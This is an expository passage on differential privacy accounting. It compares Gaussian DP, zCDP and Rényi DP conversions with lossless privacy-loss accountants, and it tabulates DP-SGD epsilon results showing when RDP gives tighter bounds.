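Gaussian differential privacy uses one particular trade-off function as its yardstick. A mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy, or μ-GDP, if telling its outputs on x and x′ apart is at least as hard as telling a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean μ, both with variance 1. In symbols, the trade-off function must be at least

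G_μ(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − μ)

at every a, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Gaussian noise satisfies this with μ = Δ/σ and no slack. Under composition the squares of the μ's add.

Every μ-GDP mechanism satisfies zCDP with ρ = μ²/2. The reverse is false with the same numbers, and until November 2026 nobody had worked out the right ones. Chen and colleagues proved that every ρ-zCDP mechanism satisfies GDP with

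μ = 2Φ⁻¹( e^t/(1 + e^t) ), where t solves ρ = t · tanh(t/2),

and that no smaller μ works. The worst mechanism is again randomized response, here with a loss of ±t.

For ρ = 0.5 this gives μ = 1.28. Gaussian noise with σ = 1 has μ = 1, so converting its guarantee from GDP to zCDP and back raises μ by 28%. The increase is 25% for very small ρ and approaches 100% as ρ grows. GDP and zCDP are therefore equivalent up to a constant, which explains why lower bounds on the error of private estimates are so similar under both.

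Converting through μ is a poor choice for an analyst who wants a single ε at a small δ. For ρ = 0.5, it gives μ = 1.28 and then ε = 5.86 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which is worse than the basic conversion. The comparison with normal distributions also has to cover randomized response at moderate error rates, and the larger μ this requires loosens the bound in the tail.

The order of the steps matters as well. Converting each mechanism to GDP first and then composing always gives a smaller μ than adding the ρ's and converting the total. Ten releases known only to satisfy 0.5-zCDP give μ = 4.06 in the first order and 4.99 in the second. (If all ten are in fact Gaussian, the true value is 3.16.)

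Some mechanisms can be converted to GDP without going through zCDP. Chen and colleagues give a sharp conversion for the exponential mechanism, whose privacy loss lies in an interval of width ν. At ν = 5 it gives μ = 2.87, while converting through the exact ρ gives μ = 3.11. A Rényi bound at a single finite order does not in general imply GDP with any finite μ.

### Lossless accountants

A lossless accountant avoids the problem by keeping the whole distribution of the privacy loss. One common kind stores the probability of every possible loss on a fine grid. To compose two mechanisms, it computes the distribution of the sum of their losses, and at the end it computes δ from the exact formula. Others work with trade-off functions or the characteristic function of the loss. All of these approaches are mathematically equivalent. Libraries for private training such as Opacus and JAX-Privacy offer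 lossless accountants alongside RDP.

For the Gaussian release above, such an accountant gives 4.38, up to grid error. It seems obvious that it must always do at least as well as RDP, because it starts with more information and loses none.

The argument that the lossless accountant can't give a looser bound rests on an unstated premise, that both accountants use the same worst-case pair. An accountant needs the distribution of the privacy loss for one step before it can compose anything, and that distribution depends on which neighbouring datasets are compared. Accountants therefore use a worst-case pair, or dominating pair, which consists of two distributions P and Q that are at least as easy to tell apart as the mechanism's outputs on any neighbouring datasets.

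An RDP accountant can use a different pair of distributions at each order, because the pair only has to be worst at that order. A lossless accountant needs one pair that is worst at every threshold ε, including negative ones, because a negative loss in one step can cancel a positive loss in another.

Asoodeh and colleagues had earlier found that, with their better conversion, RDP gave a smaller ε than trade-off functions for private training with σ = 0.6 and 10,000 steps. But they used a normal approximation to the composed trade-off function instead of calculating it exactly, so their comparison provides little evidence about lossless accountants.

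### When RDP beats a lossless accountant

Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, found a real case in DP-SGD. Every batch contains the same fraction q of the records, and neighbouring datasets have the same number of records but differ in the value of one.

Three gradients matter in each step: those of the person's record in x, the replacement record in x′, and the ordinary record whose place one of these takes in the batch. After clipping, any two differ by at most 2C, which is 2/σ standard deviations of the noise.

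Bok proved that, at each order, the worst case puts the three gradients at the corners of a triangle with at least two sides of length 2/σ. Only the third side is left to choose:

- If the third side has length zero, the replacement is the same as the ordinary record. The comparison is then between plain Gaussian noise and a mixture, as in the earlier analysis of sampled Gaussian noise. This is the worst case at high orders. For σ = 4 and q = 0.01, it holds at every order above 44.
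- If the third side also has length 2/σ, the triangle is equilateral. For small q this is the worst case at low orders.

In between, the accountant searches over the length of the third side numerically. (Three vectors of length C can't actually all be 2C apart, so the equilateral case is slightly more pessimistic than anything that can happen, and there may be room for a tighter RDP bound still.)

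For the lossless accountant, no single pair of distributions is the worst case at every threshold. At positive thresholds, the worst case is the mixture against plain noise, and at negative thresholds the order reverses. Existing accountants combine the two cases into one artificial pair that is as bad as the worse case at each threshold, which loosens the bound at every step.

Bok computed ε for nine numbers of steps from 250 to 64,000, six noise levels, three values of q and two of δ. The RDP accountant used the sharper conversion and the best whole-number order up to 256. These are some of the results for q = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶:

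| Noise and accountant | 250 steps | 1,000 steps | 4,000 steps | 16,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1, RDP | 13.77 | 17.79 | 20 or more | 20 or more |
| σ = 1, lossless | 10.27 | 16.96 | 20 or more | 20 or more |
| σ = 2, RDP | 1.77 | 2.44 | 4.75 | 10.48 |
| σ = 2, lossless | 1.34 | 2.51 | 5.28 | 11.83 |
| σ = 4, RDP | 0.41 | 0.78 | 1.63 | 3.46 |
| σ = 4, lossless | 0.40 | 0.83 | 1.75 | 3.75 |
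| σ = 8, RDP | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 1.51 |
| σ = 8, lossless | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 1.53 |

With enough steps and moderate noise, RDP gives the smaller ε. The largest reduction in the grid, at σ = 2 and 32,000 steps, is from 18.16 to 15.83, or about 13%, which is useful but modest.

The relative loss can be much larger. With q = 0.0025, σ = 3, δ = 10⁻⁸ and only 250 steps, RDP gives ε = 0.58, about three times the 0.18 from the lossless accountant. Both values are small, so the difference may not matter in practice.

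### Why the winner changes

In the limit of many steps and small q, both totals behave like Gaussian releases, and Bok derived the size of each. The stitched pair always gives the larger one. Expressed as the standard deviation of the total loss, it exceeds the value behind the RDP bound by these amounts:

| σ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess of the stitched pair | 6% | 17% | 14% | 9% |

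RDP loses roughly 7% to 10% on conversion, as the Gaussian example showed. The difference between the two explains fairly well why RDP is ahead at σ = 2 and σ = 4, about level at σ = 8, and behind at σ = 1. Bok also proved that in this limit RDP gives the smaller δ at every noise level once ε is large enough, although at σ = 1 this probably happens only when ε is too large to be useful.

With few steps, RDP gives a loose ε because the RDP curve of a sampled Gaussian step rises steeply at high orders, which limits the orders an analyst can use. For q = 0.0025 and σ = 3, the rise begins near order 28. At that order and δ = 10⁻⁶, the conversion alone adds 0.35 to ε, which already exceeds the lossless total of 0.14 for 250 steps.

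How the analyst bounds the RDP curve matters at least as much as the choice between frameworks. For σ = 4, q = 0.01 and 16,000 steps, the 2018 bound for fixed-size batches gives ε = 7.44. A bound that Birrell and colleagues published in 2024 gives 3.76, essentially the same as the lossless 3.75, and Bok's gives 3.46. Most of the gap between 7.44 and the lossless value therefore comes from the 2018 bound rather than from RDP itself.

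This result doesn't make moments more informative than the full distribution. For a single Gaussian release, both accountants use the same worst-case pair, and RDP can't match the lossless accountant. RDP's advantage here comes from how people currently construct the worst-case pair for lossless accountants. Bok leaves open whether a valid construction can avoid the stitching. If one can, the advantage could disappear.

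### Where RDP remains the tractable tool

Some analyses use RDP because nothing else is manageable. Riess and colleagues name two of them.

Individual accounting tracks each person's own privacy loss instead of assuming the worst case for everyone. In DP-SGD, a record whose gradient is much shorter than the clipping threshold barely changes the sum, so its privacy loss is smaller than the standard analysis assumes. Because that loss depends at each step on the current model, and therefore on all earlier outputs, whole loss distributions can't simply be added up. RDP bounds at a fixed order can still be added up for each person. A method that Feldman and Zrnic published in 2021 does this and stops using a record once its total reaches the limit.

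The other is the choice of hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that are fixed before training. Trying many settings and publishing only the best model still uses the data in every run. Composing all the runs would give a valid privacy bound, but a very large one. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021), by Papernot and Steinke, bounds the total privacy loss when the number of runs is random. The bound needs only the RDP curve of a single run, and at a given order it grows with the logarithm of the expected number of runs. The final step is the same sharper conversion to (ε, δ), so the result has the same conversion loss.
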